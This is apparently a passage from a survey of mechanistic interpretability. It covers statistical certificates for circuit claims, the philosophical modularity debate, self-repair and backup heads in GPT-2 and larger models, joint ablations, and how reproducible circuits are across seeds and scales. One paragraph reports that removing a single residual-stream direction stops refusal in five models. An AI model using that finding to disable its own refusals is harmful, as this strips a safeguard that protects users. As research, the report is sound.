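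With 100 prompts per task, the radius for GPT-2 small ranged from 8 to 59 edits. On the indirect-object task it was 9, and the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one at the same accuracy. The largest radius, 59, required a deletion probability of 0.99, which leaves an average of only one prompt per run. On images, large radii damaged the circuits when there were 50 examples, but not when there were 1,000.

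The amount of computation needed depends on the discovery method. If the method scores each example separately, researchers can store the scores and reuse them. In the image experiments, this reduced the computation for 1,000 runs to about 2.4 times that of a single run. Without reusable scores, 1,000 runs take about 1,000 times as much computation as one.

Switching a set of 100 prompts to a different template would take far more than nine edits. The certificate also doesn't show that the circuit is right, because a method that always chose the same wrong components would pass for any dataset.

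### Checking results as they come in

The numbers in the first table apply when the researcher decides how many tests to run before seeing any results. Researchers often check the results as they go and stop when the results seem good enough.

Suppose an account fails 5% of the time, and a researcher wants to certify that it fails less often than that. The researcher runs 59 tests and certifies the account if all of them succeed. If not, the researcher continues to 93 tests and allows one failure, then to 124 and allows two. Each rule alone has at most a 5% chance of producing a false certificate, but using the first two together raises the chance to 7.5%, and using all three raises it to 9.3%. A researcher who kept extending the tests this way would almost certainly get a false certificate eventually.

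*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, from July 2026, solves this with confidence sequences, which give an interval after every test, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true average. The researcher can therefore check after every test and stop at any time. The simplest version divides the 5% risk among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th a share of $0.05 \times 6/(\pi^2n^2)$. After 2,000 tests its margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 if the researcher had committed to 2,000 tests in advance.

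A more efficient version treats the tests as bets. For each possible average $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that $m$ is wrong. After $n$ tests the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\right)$$

where $Y_t$ is the score on test $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is the stake, which the gambler chooses before seeing that score. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore reject any $m$ against which the gambler does reach 20 dollars. This happens quickly when the scores vary little. In the experiments, betting usually reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

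One experiment copied the activations of 13 heads in GPT-2 small from a clean run into a corrupted one and measured how much of the original logit difference this restored. The betting method certified an average recovery of at least 90% after 102 samples and at least 95% after 357. The simpler version needed 1,875 samples to certify 90% and had not certified 95% after 2,000. But the score caps recovery at 100%, so a circuit that overshoots, as Nainani and colleagues' circuit did when "Mary" was repeated, would still get a perfect score.

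Researchers can also search for failures while testing without biasing the estimate. If they sample a rare intervention ten times as often as it occurs in the distribution they care about, they weight each of its results by one tenth. A researcher who tests many circuits and reports the best needs to hold each one to a stricter standard, for example by dividing the 5% risk equally among them.

### The minimum cost of a claim

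*Same behavior, different mechanism*, from November 2026, gives a lower limit on the number of tests that any certificate needs. Let $\theta$ be the network's actual mechanism, and let $\theta'$ stand for any mechanism that would make the claim false. The information distance from $\theta$ to the nearest such mechanism is

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

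Here $w_a$ is the share of trials that use intervention $a$, and $P^a_\theta$ is the distribution of its outcomes on randomly drawn prompts. The KL divergence measures how much evidence an average trial gives against $\theta'$. The researcher chooses the mix of interventions that best separates $\theta$ from its nearest rival.

A certificate that wrongly asserts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, and is sure to assert this true one eventually, needs on average at least

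$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*(\theta)}$$

trials. If $D^*$ is zero, some false alternative is indistinguishable from the truth under the available interventions, and more trials don't help. When $D^*$ is positive, an adaptive procedure approaches the bound as $\alpha$ gets smaller, without any advance knowledge of the mechanism.

Take the claim that swapping the outputs of certain heads changes the model's answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is:

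| True success rate | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|
| 100% | 28 |
| 99% | 42 |
| 95% | 179 |
| 91% | 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 21,000 |

The cost grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold. In GPT-2 small, the best set of three heads succeeds 90.5% of the time and the best set of four 98.2%. Certifying that at most three heads suffice therefore takes at least 21,000 trials or so, while the bound for at most four is about 55. (Models of the same design trained from other seeds need only two heads.)

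#### Why a wide margin may not help

A claim that is true by a wide margin can still take many tests to certify if it concerns a quantity that researchers calculate by selecting something with one measure and then reporting another.

The clearest example is integrated information, which one theory of consciousness uses to measure how much a system depends on the connections between its parts. To calculate it, researchers compare many ways of cutting the system, select the cut that loses the least information per severed connection, and report that cut's total loss. In one small network, the best two cuts are tied. One severs 3 connections and loses about 0.27 bits, and the other severs 10 and loses about 0.89 bits, so both lose about 0.089 bits per connection. A tiny change in the network therefore determines which cut is selected and whether the reported value is 0.27 or 0.89 bits.

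Suppose the claim is that a value exceeds 0.5 bits, and the true value is 0.89, a margin of 0.39 bits. To certify the claim, a researcher has to show that the second cut loses less per connection than the first. The closer the two scores are, the more trials this takes. As the network approaches the point where the cuts tie, the margin stays near 0.39 bits, but each halving of the distance to that point quadruples the number of trials needed.

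Circuit size also depends on a threshold, since researchers select sets of heads by their success rate and report the size of the smallest set that passes. That size doesn't show how close the set came to failing.

#### One example or every alternative

Because one successful circuit is enough to show that at most $k$ parts suffice, the number of tests needed to support that claim depends mainly on how far the circuit scores above the threshold, and less on how many candidates the researcher tried first. Researchers commonly choose the best candidate and confirm it on the same prompts, but this is unreliable. It accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

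The claim that no smaller circuit suffices covers every smaller set of heads, but most of these are easy to rule out. If a set's true success rate were at least 90%, it would fail two tests in a row at most 1% of the time, so failing both is enough to reject it with 95% confidence. Testing many sets doesn't require a stricter standard for each one. If the claim is false, at least one smaller circuit suffices, and the researcher would accept the claim only after wrongly rejecting that circuit.

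The total number of trials still grows with the number of sets. In the larger models below, ruling out each head individually took 672 to 2,560 trials, and ruling out every pair took 110,000 to 330,000. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small has far too many smaller sets to reject one at a time.

### Audits of larger models

The researchers then tested the theory on seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. Before running the final trials, they recorded the claims, the candidate sets and how many trials they expected each claim to need. Each final trial used a newly drawn pair of prompts.

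They certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of at most $k$ heads suffices, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of trials fell within the range they had expected to contain it 80% of the time. The three claims they did not certify were all in the smallest model at a threshold of 98%. For those claims, the best sets succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time, too close to the threshold for 200,000 trials to be enough.

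The success rate is high partly because the researchers registered only claims that the pilot suggested were true. Many of the claims also concern the same model and task at different thresholds. The accuracy of the predicted test counts is more impressive, because it lets researchers plan how many tests a claim will need before they start. Each certificate allowed a 5% risk of error, so a few of the 220 could have been false, but every certified set also exceeded its threshold on a separate sample.

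*Same behavior, different mechanism* reports a similar audit of refusal. In five models, 120 to 200 trials were enough to certify that, for more than 90% of harmful requests, removing one direction from the residual stream stops the model from refusing. A response counted as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so the result doesn't show how often the models gave harmful help.

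### Reliability and range

These methods all measure reliability within a chosen set of interventions or changes to the data, but none determines whether that set is wide enough for the account to count as deep. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* shows how much the choice matters by comparing a network that recognizes handwritten digits with a compressed version of it. When the test swapped each internal unit with probability 0.1, the two agreed 99% of the time, and 64 tests certified at least 90% agreement. Agreement fell to 69% when the probability was 0.5.

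Another example is the three heads certified for GPT-2 small, all S-Inhibition heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. The trials swapped head outputs only at the last token, on 12 templates, between prompts that differed only in which name was repeated. The rest of the model kept working, including the heads that detect the repetition and those that copy the answer. So the result shows which heads are enough to redirect the answer at the last token, which doesn't conflict with a circuit of 26 heads for the whole task. More trials of the same kind would not show what happens when the signal is at half strength or the sentence has a different structure.

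A researcher who cares about depth should therefore usually spread the tests over several kinds of intervention. At 95% confidence, about 3,000 successful tests of one kind show that its failure rate is below 0.1%. The same number of successful tests, divided equally among ten kinds, can show that all ten failure rates are below 1%.

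## Whether parts keep their roles when other parts change

An account of a circuit can pass thousands of tests that each change one head and still fail when two heads change together. The claim "Head 9.9 copies the name to the output" is about only one head, but the evidence for it comes from a model in which the other 143 heads were mostly working normally. If head 9.9's role depends on which other heads are present, the claim may be false once someone removes one of them. A mechanism is modular if its parts keep their roles when other parts change, and philosophers disagree about whether causal claims require modularity.

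### The dispute over modularity

Daniel Hausman and Woodward defined modularity in *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition* (1999), and Woodward developed the idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Suppose a set of equations describes a system, and each equation gives one variable as a function of its direct causes. The equations are modular if someone can set any one variable from outside and override only that variable's equation, so that all the others still hold. In the barometer example, nailing the dial in place overrides the equation that links it to air pressure, but the equation that links air pressure to storms still holds.

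Hausman and Woodward argue that causal claims need this property. In their view, $X$ causes $Y$ if an intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. The intervention has to override whatever normally sets $X$. If the intervention also altered the equation for $Y$, then $Y$ might change even though $X$ had no influence on it, and we could not learn from the experiment whether $X$ causes $Y$. They add that different equations should describe different mechanisms, and that two mechanisms are different only if we could in principle interfere with one without affecting the other.

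Cartwright objects that the parts of many real systems can't be changed separately like this. One example is a carburettor, which mixes fuel with air for a car's engine. One equation gives the fuel in the chamber as a function of the airflow, and another gives the airflow as a function of the air pressure. But the coefficients in both depend on the shape of the chamber, so a mechanic who reshapes it to change one equation also changes the other. The equations still seem to describe correctly what causes what.

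A natural reply is that modularity concerns setting variables, not redesigning the machine. Someone could inject fuel straight into the chamber, which would override the first equation without affecting the second. Hausman and Woodward also require the other equations to hold only for some range of settings. If nobody could separate two equations even in principle, Hausman and Woodward can say that the equations describe a single mechanism. These replies seem to answer the carburettor objection, but an intervention that is possible in principle may be impossible in practice. All the available evidence then comes from changes that disrupt several things at once.

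### Fixed equations and changing roles

Each component of a neural network computes a fixed function of its inputs, so researchers can overwrite any activation without changing the function that any later component computes. The network's layer-by-layer equations are therefore modular by construction.

The roles researchers assign to heads are not necessarily modular. A role such as "moves the name" summarizes what a head does on certain prompts in the intact model. Ablating an earlier head changes the inputs to later heads, so a later head can produce a very different output even though it still computes the same function.

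Suppose a Name Mover head adds $A$ to the logit of the correct name, and a later head adds $B = 2 - A$. If $A$ is normally 1.8, the later head adds only 0.2, and a researcher might decide that it hardly matters. If someone ablates the Name Mover, $A$ becomes 0 and the later head adds 2. The later head's contribution is small only while the Name Mover is working, but the equation for $B$ holds in both cases. The later head has therefore kept its role if we define the role by its rule for responding to inputs, but not if we define it by its usual output.

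### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once and, to their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their path patching in the damaged model and found other heads that now wrote the name to the output. They called the eight with the largest effect Backup Name Movers. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resemble Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly copy "John", the wrong answer.

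They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network at each step and so favors networks with backup parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Compensation can therefore arise without dropout, although dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

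"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) compares two measures of each attention layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when everything else stays at its normal value. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated, by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and the later layers recompute. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

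After an ablation in the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the drop in the top answer's logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less after the ablation.

### What causes self-repair

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads, and they used ordinary text instead of one kind of prompt. They defined self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model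 families, but it varied widely from one token to the next, even for a single head, and ablation sometimes improved the model's prediction.

One cause is the rescaling of the residual stream, which involves no other head or neuron. The last rescaling, just before the logits, divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to some smaller value $S'$ and everything left counts for more. If $L$ is the original logit and $D$ is the direct effect that the ablation removes, then with all other components frozen the logit changes by

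$$\Delta L = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)L - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

With invented values of $L = 15$, $D = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's effect, although no other component has taken over its function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

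Another cause of self-repair is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but they differ between prompts. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair.

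Rushing and Nanda also observed that the Backup Name Movers move names on other text without any ablation. They also do this on indirect-object prompts if given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on one kind of prompt, but is probably a poor description of their general function.

### Compensation as a fixed rule

Because self-repair was so noisy, Rushing and Nanda doubted that it had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. They believe compensating parts follow a fixed rule that already operates in the intact model, as the head in the $B = 2 - A$ example does.

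They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the margin between "true" and "false". They set these neurons to various strengths $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. At each strength, they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict. If the component switched on only once the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, it roughly followed a straight line:

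$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

For example, if $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.8, the component contributes −0.3 in a normal run and 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 0. A researcher who compared the model only before and after the ablation might conclude that the component had compensated for it.

Sixty-eight of the 81 later components tested had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Most of the 81 were single neurons or directions in a layer's output. Lines fitted at $\lambda$ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at half strength fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

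This is good evidence that many compensating parts keep their rule while their input changes, but not yet for a general law. The four larger models were tested on only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs favored or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. The lines also level off below $\lambda = -1$. The rule doesn't explain why training produces parts that push against the right answer.

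Opposition between layers seems to be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer in much of the network partly cancels the previous layer's output, even on ordinary text. When they doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes pushed in the direction of the missing output, which looks like compensation. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's Backup Name Movers.

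### Ablating two parts together

To find out whether two parts cover for each other, researchers need four runs: one with the model intact, one without $A$, one without $B$ and one without both. Here are some invented scores:

| Parts ablated | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | |
| $A$ | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| $B$ | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.9 | 2.1 |

If the parts worked independently, the joint drop would be 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The interaction is the difference between the actual joint drop and this sum:

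$$I = 2.1 - (0.3 + 0.1) = 1.7$$

Someone who ablated one part at a time would miss the 1.7 and might leave both parts out of the circuit. The 1.7 is also the difference between how much ablating $B$ worsens performance when $A$ is absent (1.8) and when $A$ is present (0.1).

The interaction can also be negative. If $A$ passes a signal to $B$ and the answer depends on both, ablating either one might lower the score from 3.0 to 1.0, and ablating the other as well would not lower it further. The single drops sum to 4.0 but the joint drop is 2.0, so the interaction is −2.0.

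Neuroscientists use the same design. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain region that mice use to plan movements. When the experimenters briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the indirect-object circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the Name Movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

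*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a larger ratio in ten small transformers that sorted lists of numbers. Ablating certain parts one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. In one of the ten models, the single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

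Ye's claim that the joint damage is 14 times greater than the individual results predict overstates the interaction, because it compares the joint drop with the average single drop instead of the sum of the single drops. Ye also selected these parts partly because they had little effect individually. In another of the ten models, the joint drop was 14 points and the average single drop was 9, so the joint drop was smaller than the sum.

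Accuracy can also mislead in this test. Suppose the logit difference is 3, and $A$ and $B$ each contribute 2 to it without interacting. Ablating either leaves a difference of 1 and a correct answer, while ablating both gives −1 and a wrong one. Accuracy drops only when both are ablated, even though neither part compensates for the other. Some of Ye's effect could arise this way, so it is better to measure interactions in logits.

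#### Finding the right pairs

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and testing them all would still miss backups that matter only when three or more heads are removed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proved that the joint effect of a set of parts is the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms.

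Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by ablating a known set of heads and then testing each remaining head with and without that set. They rank heads by how much their importance grows. For the Name Movers, this means testing 141 candidates. This ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based only on the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was not just finding heads that matter in any damaged model. But researchers must already know which set of heads to ablate. The growth in a head's importance also combines many interactions, some of which can cancel out.

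Activation patching can warn, with less computation, that a head's importance depends on other parts of the model, though it doesn't identify those parts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that patching a head from corrupt into clean and from clean into corrupt gives results that differ by the interaction between that head and the rest of the model, so a large gap is a sign of dependence. In GPT-2 small, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of heads when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names (a rank correlation of 0.92), but much less similar rankings when it used three unrelated names (0.51).

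### Freezing or recomputing the later layers

After ablating a head, researchers can let the later layers recompute or freeze them at their values from the clean run. Suppose ablating head $A$ reduces performance by 2.0 with the later layers frozen and by 0.3 when they recompute. Both numbers are correct, but they measure the effects of different interventions.

Freezing the other components measures what $A$ itself supplied, given what they were doing, which is what someone needs to know to trace where the answer came from on a given run. This is close to the definition of a direct cause that Millière and Buckner take from Woodward in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. On that definition, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ with all other variables held fixed. Recomputing the other components shows what would happen if $A$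 were removed, so someone who plans to delete the head needs that measurement instead.

Freezing everything else combines activations that the model might never produce together. It also makes early parts look useless, because they mostly act through later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

Freezing only the suspected backup is often more informative. In the invented example, ablating $A$ leaves a score of 2.7 when $B$ is free to respond. If the score drops to 1.2 with $B$ frozen at its clean output, $B$'s response added 1.5 to the score. If it stays at 2.7, $B$ didn't compensate by changing its output, and the interaction must arise later, such as in the final rescaling.

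After Gong and colleagues ablated the Name Movers, freezing the eight documented backups removed another 0.57 of the logit difference. Freezing the eight heads that the researchers ranked highest removed 0.90. When they held the normalization at its clean values, the backups still showed about 80% of their growth in importance. Rescaling is therefore not the main reason the backups compensate, even if it explains much of the self-repair elsewhere.

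### Adding the backups to the account

Let $a$ be 1 if $A$ is intact and 0 if someone has ablated it. An account that mentions only $A$ might be

$$Y = 2.7 + 0.3a$$

which is right as long as $B$ is working. If $b$ records the state of $B$ in the same way, this equation gives all four scores in the table:

$$Y = 0.9 + 2.0a + 1.8b - 1.7ab$$

By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, the second account is deeper, because it turns the state of $B$ from a background condition into a variable.

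The disadvantage of an equation with every possible interaction is its size. It needs 4 coefficients for two parts, 8 for three and about 67 million for 26. Treating each of Wang and colleagues' seven classes of heads as one part would reduce this to 128. But the smaller equation would only cover ablations of whole classes, and the Backup Name Movers differ too much for one of them to represent the others.

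A rule for how a backup responds is more compact than a list of cases. If a backup's contribution follows a straight line like the one Ahmad and colleagues report, two numbers describe its response to the Name Movers at every strength from normal to fully inverted. But the equation with $a$ and $b$ covers only parts that are fully present or fully absent.

Adding backup heads to a circuit has partly improved how well it matches the full model under ablation. Gong and colleagues ablated the Name Movers and compared how much the logit difference fell in a circuit and in the full model. For a circuit without the backups, the two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from their ranking reduced this to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a difference of 0.50. They chose the heads by their behaviour under this same ablation, so the result doesn't show that the larger circuit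 would also match the model better under other ablations.

Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit failed a completeness test even though it includes the eight backups, which is a reason to doubt that including backups is enough. When they ran the same search on a smaller circuit without the backups, the worst gaps between circuit and model were about as large. The backups therefore make the account hold under ablation of the Name Movers, but not under ablation of an arbitrary combination of heads.

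A researcher can also leave out the backup heads and state the condition instead: "with the other heads intact, head 9.9 copies the name to the output". This description is enough to predict what the unmodified model will do, but not what will happen when someone prunes or edits several heads at once.

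## Repeating the analysis across seeds, checkpoints and model sizes

So far, every test of a circuit has examined a single trained network. Developers retrain their models, continue training them and build larger versions, and an explanation that holds for one network may fail for the next. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Changing only the seed usually produces a model that is about as accurate but has different weights throughout. A circuit is reproducible if researchers find it again in models trained from another seed, at another checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) or at another size. To judge this, researchers must decide what counts as the same circuit.

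### What two models could have in common

The claim that head 9.9 copies the name can't carry over to another model as worded, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping all the weights of heads 9.9 and 9.4 wouldn't change what the model computes. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes along which a finding might carry over.

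| Axis | What the models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | components that do the same job | Both have heads that copy the name. |
| Positional | where the components are, by layer number or by relative depth | The copying heads are about four fifths of the way up. |
| Developmental | when the components form | The copying heads form within the first 8 billion tokens of training. |
| Relational | how the components connect | The copying heads use a signal from heads that detect repetition. |
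| Configurational | the region or shape that the components occupy in weight space or activation space | The copying heads' weights lie in the same region of weight space. |

Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and treats the other axes as additional ways to compare them. The claim that two models use the same algorithm combines the functional and relational axes, since it means that components with the same functions pass information in the same order.

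### Regular in time, irregular in place

Trott tested two of the axes on a very simple component, the head that attends to the previous token. The study covered nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints each. The models read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, each head $h$ got the score

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

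where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that token $i$ gives to the token before it. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

The highest-scoring head in every model developed on nearly the same schedule. Scores rose sharply between about 512 and 2,000 training steps, or roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all sizes and seeds. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

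The location of these heads was much less regular. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

The regular timing is a real but limited finding. The score measures where a head attends, and Trott did not test what the heads contribute to the output. Because Trott tracked only the highest-scoring head, the results show that each model has at least one head that attends to the previous token, but not whether all the models have the same number of them. Attending to the previous token is also so useful and simple that one would expect every language model to learn it. Trott accepts this and treats the study as an easy test that any theory of reproducibility should pass.

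Models' predictions can also diverge across seeds while their components form at the expected time. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the next-token predictions of Pythia models differed between five seeds. The models became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they learned to use context, which is when the previous-token heads form. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ones hardly did. On rare words, the fully trained models differed more than they had before training.

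This complicates comparing mechanisms across seeds. Two models with the same accuracy on a task can assign different probabilities to the possible answers, so a difference between their circuits may partly reflect a difference in their outputs.

### Circuits across training and scale

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model had 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens. They studied four tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, choosing a plausible end year, and making a verb agree with its subject. At each checkpoint, they searched for a small circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

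The timing was again similar across model sizes. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name Mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the period when the models learned to identify indirect objects. All the models trained on the same dataset, so the timing may be similar because it depends on how often each skill helps predict that data.

The roles of individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a Name Mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 stopped promoting the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", just as head 11.0 began doing so more strongly. The model's performance did not decline.

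To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues studied indirect object identification in the models with at least 160 million parameters. They divided the circuit into three steps, as Wang and colleagues had done for GPT-2 small. For each step, they ablated the heads thought to perform it and compared the effect with that of ablating every head that could have contributed. The heads that act directly on the output accounted for more than 70% of the full effect, and the heads for the other steps generally accounted for more than 50%. These percentages didn't change dramatically during training, even when individual heads changed function.

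This is good evidence that the main steps persisted. But if a step accounts for 50% of the possible effect, the other half comes from heads outside the description, and those could have changed. Some heads did differ between models. The 160-million-parameter circuit lacked the Duplicate Token heads found in the larger ones, and the heads that suppress names already in the text push down the right answer in GPT-2 small but the wrong answer in Pythia. Whether the two model families use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

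Circuit size also correlated with model size, at between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues point out that they studied only one model family and tasks simple enough for small models. Harder tasks allow more possible algorithms, so the agreement may not extend to them.

### Matching heads between retrained models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared seeds on a much larger scale. They trained 26 kinds of transformer with 2 to 12 layers, some without MLP blocks. They trained each kind from 50 different seeds, except the two 12-layer kinds, which they trained from five.

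Their method looks for each head's closest counterpart in the other copies. Let $A_h^m(p)$ be the table of attention weights that head $h$ in copy $m$ produces on prompt $p$. With $N$ copies and a set of prompts $P$, the head's matching score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\left(A_h^m(p),\,A_{h'}^n(p)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if two tables have the same pattern. The formula averages this cosine over the prompts, takes the value for the most similar head $h'$ in the same layer of another copy, and then averages over all the other copies. It uses the most similar head because the order of heads is arbitrary.

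Heads in the middle layers had the lowest scores. In a model with eight layers, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was deeper in models with more layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly but did not remove the dip.

Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers closely resemble others in the same layer, so almost any of them would provide a good match. The high scores in the early layers are therefore less impressive than they look. The middle layers contain the most distinctive heads, which are the most likely to feature in a circuit account.

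Scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of that decline could be because the first token can attend only to itself, so all heads have identical attention there, and this overlap matters less in longer prompts. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the current token have a cosine similarity of 0.2 on a 5-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token prompt, solely because of this overlap.

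The scores depended heavily on the training method. Layers with larger query weights tended to have lower scores, so Bali and colleagues trained matching models with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. This clearly raised the scores in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, but barely changed how well the models predicted text. Two laboratories could therefore train equally good models and disagree about how reproducible the heads are because they used different amounts of weight decay, which they might not think to report.

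The residual stream was more consistent between copies than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure that ignores rotations for the stream, so its scores are not directly comparable with the heads' scores. But the result fits what Tigges and colleagues found during training, since different heads can contribute to a similar overall state.

These scores don't measure whether two models share a circuit, because two heads can attend to the same tokens but copy different information from them, and a head with no close match may still have a counterpart that does the same job with a different attention pattern. The middle-layer dip suggests that a circuit may be hard to find in a retrained model, but researchers need to search for the circuit itself to find out.

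### Equally accurate models with different circuits

*Same behavior, different mechanism* compares circuits directly. The researchers first trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. For each network, they then found the smallest set of internal units whose values, when copied from another sequence, changed the output as predicted more than 90% of the time. This set contained two of the six units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

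They then compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same size that other researchers had trained with one recipe and different seeds. The task was to identify the indirect object, and they swapped attention head outputs at the last token.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair of heads | Success rate of best pair | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
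| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 99.6% | not reported | 46.6% | 3 | 4 |

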